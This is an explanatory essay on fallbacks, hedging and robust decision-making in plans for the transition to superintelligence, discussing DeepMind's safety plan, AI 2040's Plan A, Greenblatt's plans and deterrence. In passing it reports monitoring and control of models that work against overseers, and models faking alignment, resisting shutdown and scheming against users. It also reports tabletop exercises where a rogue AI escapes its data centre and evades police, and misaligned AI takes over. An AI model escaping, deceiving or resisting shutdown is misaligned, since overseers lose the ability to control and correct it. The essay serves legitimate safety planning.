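# Fallbacks and hedging in plans for the transition to superintelligence

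## What a fallback is, and why a single chain of conditions is fragile

A transition plan is a published proposal for how companies or states should get from today's artificial intelligence (AI) to superintelligence without catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four kinds of catastrophe: people lose control of AI systems, malicious actors misuse them, great powers go to war over them, or an authoritarian regime locks itself in for good. *What makes a good AI safety plan?*, a guide from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, defines a plan as something that answers "who does what, when, how and why?", so the aim of avoiding these catastrophes is not a plan by itself.

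The plans on offer fall into a few kinds:

- An international slowdown. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the United States and China act together to put superintelligence off until 2040.
- A full halt. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, want the world to build the means to stop frontier AI development and eventually to use them.
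- Deterrence between states. Each country holds its rivals back by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.
- A careful company in the lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes, among other cases, a leading developer that spends a head start of two to nine months on safety work.

Any of these can fail, and the terms for what happens then are easiest to learn from a smaller example. Suppose a couple wants to hold their wedding party in a garden. The garden party is their main plan, the course they want to follow if their assumptions hold. The assumption that matters here is dry weather. The village hall is their fallback, a different course they choose in advance in case the main plan fails. They agree to check the forecast at noon the day before and move everyone to the hall if heavy rain looks more likely than not. That agreement is a branch, a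 point in the plan where a stated event leads to a stated change of course. The forecast is the trigger, the observation that sets off the branch.

A couple planning an outdoor wedding in June are unlikely to find a free hall at a day's notice, so they book one months ahead in case it rains. The hall is a reserve, a capability that people keep ready but use only in an emergency. Without the booking, the couple could plan to move indoors but would have nowhere to go. If the weather is good, they will have paid for a hall they didn't need. That fee is the hedging cost, which is what planners give up if the main plan works in order to do better if it fails.

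The couple can roughly estimate the chance of rain because weather forecasters have a track record. Suppose instead that two forecasters use incompatible models, one giving a 10% chance of rain and the other 70%, and that neither has ever forecast this sort of weather before. The couple then face deep uncertainty, which means that people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model for estimating them. AI planners are much closer to this second situation. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios for advanced AI to inform "decisions under deep uncertainty". They included a plateau in AI capabilities and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving systems.

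### Eight conditions in a row

The case for fallbacks in AI planning starts from the way most plans are put together. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls the usual kind "depth-first": do step 1, then step 2, then step 3, where each step works only under some condition. His example is the plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. He picked it as the best of the leading companies' plans that he knew of, so he was not aiming at a soft target. Much of it concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. He lists eight conditions that the plan needs:

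1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to make them safe.
3. Google, or somebody, can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities where these exist.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses to help align later AI, or can easily spot misalignment in it, or can do without aligning it.
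6. Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research when it could do something more profitable.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human existence.
8. Alignment is a problem that a strong AI, short of superintelligence, can solve.

Dickens says there are more, and that the plan fails if any of the eight conditions is false. Such a plan is conjunctive, meaning that A, B and C must all be true. It can be unlikely to succeed even if each condition is likely to be true.

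Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9^8, or about 43%, so the plan is more likely to fail than succeed even though each step is very likely to work. For all eight to hold with 90% probability, each would need a probability of almost 99%.

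The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. With eight conditions at 90% each, the true figure could be anywhere from 20%, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 90%, if they all fail together or not at all. Some of the eight probably tend to fail together. A sudden jump in capabilities would break condition 1 and use up the time that condition 2 requires. This would push the figure above 43%. Dickens concedes in a footnote that the joint probability of all the conditions is what matters, and that the number of conditions is only a rough guide to it.

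It is unclear whether 90% is a fair guess for each link. Shah and colleagues explicitly state the first condition, "approximate continuity", which means that general capability makes no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power grow gradually. Progress can still be very fast in calendar time. In the exchange that accompanies the online essay *On Google's Safety Plan*, a critic objected that this assumption is not certain enough to support a safety argument, and pointed to past models that looked like jumps to outsiders. A defender of the plan replied that the approach should handle larger jumps than those, but admitted that "we could be wrong about discontinuous jumps."

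Condition 6 looks weaker. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* argues that AI companies already employ many human researchers and assign only a small share of them to alignment, so there is little reason to expect them to divide their artificial researchers differently. A company might answer that artificial researchers will be far more plentiful, so even a small share of them could do a lot of work. That is a reason for hope, but it hardly justifies 90%.

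Dickens's list is also somewhat hard on Google. Conditions 5 to 8 all suppose that AI does the alignment research, and he writes that the plan requires this. Shah and colleagues write in their extended abstract that their approach "may involve AI taking on more tasks involved in AI safety", and reaching an AI that does safety research is not their main target. But they do not expect people alone to supervise systems far more capable than people, so something like condition 5 still applies. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so their paper covers only an earlier part of the transition. Dickens drafted his essay soon after April 2025, finished it a year later, and says he is unsure where the companies' plans stand now. His list is best read as a demonstration on one document, and a single chain of conditions is fragile whether the right count is eight or five.

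### More than one way to succeed

The opposite of a conjunctive plan is a disjunctive one, which works if A or B or C holds. Condition 5 on the list is a small example, because it can be satisfied in three ways. If each way independently had a 50% chance of working, at least one would work 87.5% of the time, while a plan that needed all three would succeed only 12.5% of the time.

Dickens asks for whole plans with this property and calls them breadth-first. The planner pursues, say, three courses of action, chosen so that each rests on its own condition and can still succeed if the conditions behind the other two turn out false. Dickens thinks writing plans this way helps planners find the routes that depend on the fewest conditions, so they can put more effort there, and makes the biggest holes easier to see. He wants AI companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan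 failed, and governments to require plans for a list of possible futures, such as different speeds of AI progress. BlueDot gives fallbacks less weight. Its checklist asks for "backup approaches or alternative pathways" but lists them under "nice to haves", below the properties it treats as essential.

How much would a fallback buy? If the main plan works with probability p, and the fallback works with probability f *in the cases where the main plan has already failed*, then the chance of success overall is p + (1 − p) × f. With the 43% from before:

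| Illustrative case | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Eight conditions at 90% each, no fallback | 43% |
| The same, with one of the eight made certain | 48% |
| Fallback that works 10% of the time after the main plan fails | 49% |
| Fallback that works 40% of the time after the main plan fails | 66% |

A fallback with only a 40% chance of working still adds far more than perfecting one link in the chain would. Each further fallback of the same quality adds less. A second would raise the total chance of success from 66% to 79%, and a third would raise it to 88%. This fits Dickens's advice that having several whole courses of action to choose from matters more than adding contingencies within contingencies.

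The words in italics matter most, because f measures how good the fallback is when the main plan has failed, not how good it is in general. A village hall may be usable on 99 days out of 100, but the storm that floods the garden may also close the road to the hall. In AI planning, a fallback that relies on the same tests, company leadership or warning time as the main plan will tend to fail along with it, and then it belongs in the 10% row.

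Dung and Mai (2025) examined this problem for safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Suppose a developer has ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10%, the same as with one technique. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. In their analysis, the three cheapest techniques (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having weaker supervisors train stronger models) all break down under the same five conditions, including a model that learns early on to fake good behaviour and a world where judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

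The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were also the expensive ones. One of these, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Dung and Mai assessed each technique by reasoning, without experiments, and describe their analysis as highly exploratory. But if they are even roughly right, the cheapest fallback is likely to fail alongside the main plan.

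Some conditions are necessary for every branch of a plan. A commenter on Dickens's essay asked what a breadth-first plan could look like if a single 16-hour training run made an AI wildly superhuman with no warning signs. The commenter thought the evidence on how AI improves with scale made this unlikely, but the same problem arises in milder cases. If every branch needs some warning, and warning comes only 90% of the time, the plan's chance of success can't exceed 90%, however many fallbacks it has.

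### Safeguards, second plans and room to change course

Defence in depth, the engineering term for several safeguards working at once, is a kind of redundancy but not a fallback. The couple could lay gravel on the lawn, put up a canopy and hand out umbrellas, but all of these would serve the garden party. Google's plan uses defence in depth. The developers first try to train the model not to pursue misaligned goals, and they surround it with monitoring and access controls in case the training has not worked. Shah and colleagues introduce the second line of defence with the phrase "should this fail", which makes it sound like a fallback, and Dickens counts it as a little bit of breadth. But both lines run at the same time and serve the same course, which is to go on building and using the system. If both fail, the company still has to decide what to do instead.

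*What's the short timeline plan?*, by Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further by making the order of its safeguards depend on a condition. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words. As long as that text stays readable and honest, Hobbhahn would make close monitoring of it the main defence. The second would be "control", meaning methods that assume the model is working against its overseers. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, he would swap the two. This changes the response but not the overall course, because he deliberately assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing. He acknowledges the plan's limits, comparing his list to adding brakes to a car without having thought about airbags, seatbelts or crumple zones.

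A second plan is a different course of action. An AI company would have one if it intended to have its own models solve alignment, but had decided beforehand to press governments for a halt if that research had stalled by a certain point.

People can also prepare to change course without having decided where to go. The couple may not have booked any hall, but they have every guest's phone number and a contract under which the caterer will deliver anywhere in the district. The closest match among the AI proposals is what Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt today should want humanity to be able to carry one out. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve and switching to them if, say, models trained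 in the current way turn out to resist being shut down.

The weakest form of this ability is a promise to revise the plan as evidence comes in. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to evolve, which is reasonable for a young field. They also aim for an "anytime" approach, made up of measures the company can put in place quickly if powerful AI arrives early. But revision takes time, and having enough time is condition 2 on Dickens's list. A company that counts on revising its plan after a failure is therefore relying on a condition that may be the one that failed.

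### A playbook instead of a plan

The discussion so far assumes that a plan is the right thing to want. Holden Karnofsky (2023) doubted this in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He wrote that people need a plan when doing nothing is sure to fail and success takes several deliberate steps, as in starting a company. He thought AI risk was different, because there was a decent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the people worried about it gained no further influence and made no surprising discoveries. He therefore proposed a playbook, a set of plays that each improve the odds somewhat, where people try several and do more of whatever works.

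He offered four plays: alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI developers, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He asked how a small success in each would help, and whether a big success could put the world in a good position even if the other three went badly. For instance, a careful company with a lead of several months could use early human-level systems to do a huge amount of alignment research, or to produce convincing demonstrations of danger if that research got nowhere. He admitted that the big-success case for information security was rather far-fetched. He also disclosed that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that might become the careful leader, and that she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

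A playbook is disjunctive, much like a breadth-first plan. Karnofsky and the planners disagree mostly about how things will go by default. If the world has a fair chance anyway, each play adds a few percentage points of its own. If survival requires a chain of unlikely things, the probabilities multiply. When the rest of the chain has a 5% chance of holding, perfecting one more link cannot lift the total above 5%. Barnett and Scher think the current course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, which would explain why they want a plan. Karnofsky acknowledged that many people held this view but said he mostly could not see where their confidence came from.

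His text is also three years old and partly out of date. The voluntary standards he asked readers to imagine now exist in some form as safety frameworks, in which a company sets out which AI capabilities require which safeguards. Hobbhahn called such documents a great step in the right direction but still found them too vague. With AI this capable, he wrote, "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible", and he wanted companies to publish detailed plans so that outsiders could criticise them. Critics can find a missing step in a plan, as Dickens did with Google's. It is much harder to find one in a list of helpful activities, since no single item on it has to succeed. The advice to do more of what works also doesn't include a trigger, so a company that follows it can keep trying plays without ever having decided what would make it stop.

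## What the published plans say they would do if they failed

Anyone can claim to have a fallback, so it helps to ask planners specific questions. Have they named another course of action and said what would make people switch to it? Is anyone preparing what it would need? Who decides whether to switch? What would people still have if the original plan failed? Have the planners said what their plan costs, or how likely it is to work?

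In *AI 2040* and later interviews and comment threads, the AI Futures Project explains at least part of what it would do if its plan failed. Under that plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify. They ban rapid, self-accelerating AI research and make developers publish how they train their models, which gives other companies and countries time to catch up so that nobody ends up with a monopoly. If the deal ends, both sides destroy the computing power they built under it, so that a new race won't be faster than the one they stopped.

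Other plans start from different strategies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Greenblatt describes what people worried about AI should do at several levels of political will. The table gives *AI 2040*'s answer to each question beside a comparable answer from another plan.

| Question | *AI 2040*'s Plan A | A comparable answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
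| Is another course named? | If talks fail: race China, race with guardrails, or race and sabotage China's AI | Greenblatt: five plans for five levels of political will |
| What sets it off? | Broad events: talks fail, or the deal ends | Hendrycks and colleagues: a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance |
| Is there a reserve? | Means of destroying the computing power built under the deal | Barnett and Scher: an Off Switch that can halt AI development |
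| Who decides? | Each government regulates its own companies and argues with the others case by case | Hendrycks and colleagues: rival states |
| What remains after failure? | More knowledge about alignment, a more alert public, roughly the old amount of computing power | Shah and colleagues: monitoring and access controls, if alignment training fails |
| What are the costs or odds? | 5–20% chance that something like it happens, then roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe | Supporters of a treaty-based halt: the loss of some of AI's benefits and of the US lead |

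The plans are much vaguer about what would trigger a change of course, and how that would be decided, than about what the other course would be. This vagueness matters a lot for *AI 2040*.

### If the talks fail

The scenario turns on a choice that a US president faces in 2028 or 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, went through the options in July 2026 in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview by a career-advice organisation:

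- **Plan D** stands for "default" or "do nothing". AI companies race each other, and the US races China, as fast as they can.
- **Plan C** is to "burn the lead". The US still races, but it spends its lead (the few months by which it is ahead) on regulation and guardrails.
- **Plan B** adds conflict to Plan C. The US slows down somewhat while trying to degrade Chinese AI, possibly by sabotage.
- **Plan S** is a complete stop to frontier AI development.
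- **Plan A** is the verified deal that the project recommends.

Kokotajlo said a president could choose B, C or D from the start, or turn to one of them after trying to negotiate. The project wrote a short scenario for each. In all three, the talks fail because the US refuses to let China verify that the US is keeping its side of the deal, and China finds this unacceptable.

The plan's fallback if talks fail comes from a different strategy. But it is not obvious when talks have failed. A president could give up after one bad summit, or keep negotiating for two years while American companies finish automating their own research. Kokotajlo sees the danger of waiting. His median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario starts only in 2029, so a breakthrough inside one company could come during the negotiations.

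*AI 2040* came out in early July 2026, and by the end of the month he wished it had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks China would take an American offer more seriously after seeing the US accept a disadvantage at home, and the benefits would start immediately, though China might catch up slightly. He did not mention it as a reason, but the new order also gives the plan a better fallback, because if the talks fail, the US already has rules that slow its companies down.

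The alternatives are much less developed than the main plan. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors said that the mini-scenarios for plans such as B and S were less detailed and ended without a definite outcome. The case without a deal has a longer supplement, written for a company with a modest lead, and *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the supplement's advice on when to slow down and how much risk to accept.

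This is a strange way to divide the effort, because the authors think Plan A, or something like it, has a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A does happen.

Suppose Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and then avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. Suppose also that the world gets through safely 30% of the time without it. That last number is invented, although Kokotajlo does think that AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. The overall chance of getting through is then:

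0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35.5%

| Illustrative change | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|
| No change | 35.5% |
| Chance of Plan A doubles to 20% | 41% |
| The other courses become 10 points safer | 44.5% |

The second improvement helps more because it applies in nine worlds out of ten. But making an all-out race ten points safer may be much harder than persuading two governments to sign a deal, and the project's team would probably say so. Still, by their own numbers, the neglected plans matter a lot. The exact range is only a rough guide, though. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, reports in its description of another interview that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

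### If the deal goes wrong

Kokotajlo's biggest worry about the period after the deal takes effect is that regulators will approve an AI system they wrongly believe to be safe, and companies will deploy it. This could happen at any time, but he thinks it is most likely in the first years, before regulators have built up their skills and scientists have had time to study the systems. The project wrote a branch of the scenario to show how it might happen.

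A fallback is hard to design for this case because the people who would have to trigger it have just mistakenly concluded that the system is safe. Something other than their judgement would have to raise the alarm. One reason to publish research is that scientists and rival governments could then look at the same evidence and object.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan also has safeguards that don't rely on the AI systems of the 2030s being aligned. Developers keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. If a system escapes, or makes progress towards escaping, people prepare to trade with it instead of treating it purely as an enemy. These methods would not contain a superintelligence, so the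 plan includes a long pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

Kokotajlo's second worry is that the deal falls apart. The governments might fail to agree on what is dangerous, or a war over Taiwan might end their cooperation for reasons unrelated to AI. Each side would stop showing the other its research, and each would then suspect the other of racing. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be "messy" but at least no worse than having had no deal. By then, researchers would know more about alignment and more people would understand the danger. His claim depends on the two sides destroying the new computing power as agreed, and on the collapse not leaving them more hostile than before.

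Another possible failure is that alignment remains unsolved. The obvious response is to extend the pause for as long as necessary, but Alexander gives two reasons the project would prefer not to. First, arms control treaties tend to lapse. The START and New START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and they expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, inspectors would miss some chips. The project estimates that they could locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need somewhat more than a decade to become dangerous. Meanwhile, better hardware and algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed.

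A long extension of the pause is therefore a weak fallback. The governments would need it most if alignment had proved very hard, and they would then have to maintain the deal for longer than the project itself expects to be safe.

Plan A would work more smoothly with devices that can check what data centres are doing, but nobody has yet built these at scale. Kokotajlo says the plan doesn't require them. Its best and crudest fallback is for the US and China to send people to each other's data centres to check that the chips are switched off and cold to the touch. He thinks a crash programme could get new, transparent data centres working in six to eighteen months. Leaving the chips idle would be enormously expensive, because they would not be serving customers. But people can do these inspections today, and the inspections depend on almost nothing that could fail along with the devices.

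### What happened in the exercises

The project has also tried out its plans in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo says there have been about 100. Most begin a few months before companies automate AI research, with no agreement between the US and China. They usually end with superintelligent AI systems that could easily take over if they turned out to be misaligned. In many of them, presidents suddenly reverse course after a frightening incident, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, and cooperate to shut everything down, but by then it is usually too late.

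Three or four games ended in the same position. An international agreement had closed most data centres, the US, China or both were running a secret project on a few smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was moving between laptops on the internet to avoid the police. Time ran out before it was clear which of them would win. This is an odd fallback, because the players adopted something like Plan A only after the rogue AI forced them to.

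About ten exercises started from the assumption that the US and China had informally agreed to try something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average, though a few went horribly wrong. In one, the governments limited computing power without requiring transparency, so they could not see what developers were using the remaining chips for. The limits were so severe that researchers made little progress on alignment. After a few years a new administration lifted the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. He thinks something like this happened about twice. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

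These exercises can't provide probabilities. There have been only about ten of the second type, and they skip the step that the authors think is unlikely, which is the two governments wanting a deal. The person playing the AI also decides whether it is aligned. The games are more useful for finding gaps in a plan, such as the failure without transparency. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the part of Plan A that governments are least likely to accept. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, so the plan might survive without it. But a government that adopted only the easy parts of Plan A would end up with something closer to the version that failed.

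### Fallbacks in the other strategies

Greenblatt published his five plans in October 2025, nine months before *AI 2040*, which uses the same letters for different plans. His Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work. In his Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a careful company is in the lead, and the plan ends in a hurried handoff, when people let AI systems manage further AI development. In Plan D, the company gives almost no support, and a small team of insiders does what it can with limited computing power.

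This is hedging across strategies, since someone who had hoped for a treaty can look up what to do without one. But the people using the list mostly can't choose how much political will there is, and they still have to judge it for themselves. Two safety teams reading the same news might disagree, with one expecting a treaty in six months and the other having given up on it. They would then spend those six months on different things.

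Hendrycks and colleagues mostly hedge within a single strategy, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The ability to sabotage is therefore both a fallback and the core of the main plan. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to keep this arrangement stable, including a clear ladder of escalation and data centres built well away from cities.

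Besides deterrence, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and strengthen their own economies and armed forces. These measures would still have some value if deterrence failed, but they would not stop a rival that had already hidden its project or whose project had survived an attack. A state facing such a rival would need a different course of action, and more deterrence is unlikely to provide one.

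Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios: their preferred halt, a US national project that races for control of AI, a light-touch world much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten sabotage. They don't offer the last three as fallbacks, because they think each carries an unacceptable risk. Their hedge is the Off Switch, which would let governments that had not agreed on a halt impose one quickly after a disaster. If countries also fail to build the switch, the world is left with one of those three scenarios.

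Supporters of a treaty to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely are open about its drawbacks. The world would go without some beneficial AI, and the US would give up its technological lead. Inspections might leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the enforcement system might help an authoritarian government. Supporters think the danger from racing is greater. But this list covers only the drawbacks of a treaty that works, not what they would do if it failed.

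Google DeepMind's second line of defence already runs alongside the first, so it doesn't need a trigger. Safety frameworks use capability thresholds as triggers, but a company that adds the required safeguard can carry on as before. Whether it has a fallback depends on what it does if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

Planners more often protect their preferred strategy than prepare to leave it. *AI 2040* and Greenblatt's list are partial exceptions, but their other strategies apply mainly when the preferred one never gets started. There is much less on what to do if a deal works for five years and then starts to go wrong.

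### Whether a rough plan is good enough

Kokotajlo answers critics who want more detail with the saying "Plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." He expects that if people succeed at all, they will do it by muddling through. Wars never go according to plan, he says, but an army that doesn't plan its offensives will lose. On this view, working through a detailed scenario prepares people for choices that nobody can plan in advance.

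The AI Futures Project subtitled Plan A "The least bad plan we currently know of", and Alexander says it is supposed to be a floor for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, Alexander would like people to ask whether that politician has a vision of where it all ends up, and whether it is as good as Plan A. He also asks opponents to think about what governments will do in a crisis if nobody has offered them a plan.

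The argument that the deal beats the status quo is a good reply to anyone who prefers to carry on as now. If the current course is more likely than not to end with AI turning on people, a rough plan with a 15% chance of catastrophe is a huge improvement. The argument is a weaker reply to people who like the plan and want to know what happens in year four. It is a reason to sign the deal, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether to stop a training run.

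A plan meant as a minimum can also leave out important possibilities. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that its options omit a US government takeover of the AI companies. The commenter thought a takeover would be a tempting promise in an election about AI, since so many people dislike the companies. They also doubted that a government which believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A takeover would change who signs the deal, who runs the data centres and who might abuse them, so it seems to deserve its own branch in the plan.

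The most serious complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for making decisions. Kokotajlo more or less agrees with this description. He told 80,000 Hours that the governments would at first agree only to be transparent. Each would regulate its own companies, and if one government disliked what another was doing, they would "yell at each other, bargain, threaten, plead". He hopes this would eventually become a more formal process with technical experts.

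Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A fails to settle questions of power between the United States and China. Inspectors can establish what is happening in a data centre, but that won't resolve those questions. Both countries may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who sets the capability thresholds, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who keeps the technological lead. In his view, Plan A avoids these questions by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

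A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made the same point with a story. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper on how it made its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model also became smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. The American agency that should investigate has 200 staff, because an organisation can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of them joined because they worry about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. By the time the agency has spoken to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, testers find hints that models using it are more inclined to scheme against their users. The warning takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war in the Middle East.

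Nobody in this story breaks the agreement. Each delay is ordinary, and the evidence is never strong enough to make a president threaten war. The commenter doubts that regulation of this kind could slow AI progress by more than a factor of two, but concedes that good AI assistants would probably help the agency. Although the story is fiction, it shows why a deal can fail even when everyone can see everything, if they haven't agreed how to respond to what they see.

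The project can't rely on its transparency rules to solve this. It expects them to slow research to some extent, since companies gain less from discoveries they have to share. But according to another commenter, a project member accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mainly on regulators. If so, the plan depends most on regulation, the part with the fewest agreed procedures.

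Kokotajlo has two replies. One is that the US and the Soviet Union distrusted and spied on each other during the Second World War, yet their staffs coordinated constantly without a treaty that settled every question in advance. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together in the same way. The analogy gives some reason to think rivals can cooperate, but those allies had a common enemy whose armies they could see, while the officials in the commenter's story are still arguing about whether there is a threat.

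The other reply is that the vagueness is partly deliberate. The project does not want a global regulator because it fears that one body with authority over all AI could concentrate power dangerously. That fear is reasonable, and it rules out the simplest way of making quick decisions. But two governments can agree on a trigger without sharing a regulator. For example, they could commit in advance that if either reports an unexplained jump in capabilities, both will suspend the training involved until their experts have examined it. Each government would still regulate its own companies, and the officials in the story would have had an agreed response to carry out in the first month.

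## Choosing a plan that does acceptably in many futures

Suppose two advisers to the same president disagree about alignment. One expects ordinary training methods to be good enough, so she wants the country to back a careful company in the lead. The other expects them to fail, so he wants a halt. Neither can prove the other wrong, and the president has to choose soon. Standard decision analysis would mean picking the plan that does best on average, but that requires the advisers to agree on the probability of each future, which they can't do under deep uncertainty.

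Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this situation called Robust Decision Making (RDM). Analysts begin with the plans, use a computer to find the futures in which each plan fails, and bring in probabilities at the end, if at all. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says the aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

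The method grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s RAND was building computer models of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British fleet began its two-month voyage south, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The people who later developed RDM thought it would have been more useful to ask whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

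### Running plans through thousands of futures

An RDM study has five steps:

1. The people involved list what they want, what they could do, what they are unsure about, and how they think actions lead to results. The last item usually becomes a computer model.
2. The computer runs every plan through every future. A future here is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and there may be thousands.
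3. Analysts look for what the failures have in common. Software helps them find a short description, such as "this plan fails when alignment takes more than six years and the treaty lasts less than five".
4. They compare what each plan gains and gives up in those futures.
5. They revise the plans and run them again. A revision often adds something to do now, a sign to watch for, and a response if the sign appears.

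People can do part of step 3 without a computer. RAND had already developed a technique for the US Army after the Cold War in which planners searched a written plan for "load-bearing" assumptions, meaning those that would make the plan fail if they were false. Dickens's eight conditions for Google's plan are a list of such assumptions. A computer is useful for finding combinations, since a plan may survive if either of two assumptions is false but fail if both are.

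*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000), who asked whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise low-carbon technology, or do both. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, including how fast new technologies get cheaper and how quickly users learn about them from one another. Software picked 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible while still reproducing the economic history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these futures.

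Both policies had rules for changing course. The tax dropped back to its starting level in a recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either caught on or failed. A tax alone did best if climate damage was low and markets adopted new technology smoothly. Otherwise the combination did best, and it did nearly as well even where the tax alone was better. The software then searched for futures that would overturn this result and found none, though it ran for most of the time the researchers spent writing the paper.

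### Three plans in four futures

A much smaller example, with invented scores, shows how the choice works. Suppose alignment turns out to be either easy or hard, and the leading countries either cooperate or do not. Each plan gets a score out of 100 for how well the transition goes in each of the four resulting futures.

| Plan | Easy, cooperation | Easy, no cooperation | Hard, cooperation | Hard, no cooperation |
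|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lead | 80 | 75 | 10 | 8 |
| Treaty halt | 60 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Mixed plan | 72 | 65 | 55 | 20 |

Under the company lead, the country helps a careful developer reach advanced AI first. Under the treaty halt, it puts all its effort into an agreement to stop. Under the mixed plan, companies follow domestic rules and use part of their lead to work on safety, while diplomats pursue a treaty and inspectors prepare to enforce one.

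One way to choose without probabilities is to look at regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. If u(p, f) is the score of plan p in future f, then:

regret(p, f) = (highest score of any plan in f) − u(p, f)

The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The company lead's regret is zero in the two easy futures, but its maximum is 60, in the future with hard alignment and cooperation, where it scores 10 and the treaty halt scores 70. The treaty halt's maximum regret is 45, when alignment is easy and nobody cooperates. The mixed plan has the smallest maximum, 15, so it is the minimax regret choice.

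The other way is satisficing, a word that the economist Herbert Simon used for settling on something good enough. The planner sets a pass mark t and chooses the plan that meets it in the most futures:

choose p to maximise the number of futures f in which u(p, f) ≥ t

This version is called robust satisficing, and its result depends heavily on the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Company lead passes in | Treaty halt passes in | Mixed plan passes in |
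|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 futures | 3 futures | 4 futures |
| 50 | 2 futures | 2 futures | 3 futures |
| 60 | 2 futures | 2 futures | 2 futures |
| 70 | 2 futures | 1 future | 1 future |

Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster would choose the mixed plan, but someone who insists on a very good outcome should prefer the company lead, which does very well in half the futures and very badly in the rest.

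The two advisers can now return to their probabilities. Suppose they agree that cooperation has a 50% chance, whether or not alignment is hard. The company lead then averages 77.5 if alignment is easy and 9 if it is hard, while the mixed plan averages 68.5 and 37.5. If h is the chance that alignment is hard, the two plans are equally good when:

9 × (1 − h) = 28.5 × h, so h = 9 / 37.5 = 24%

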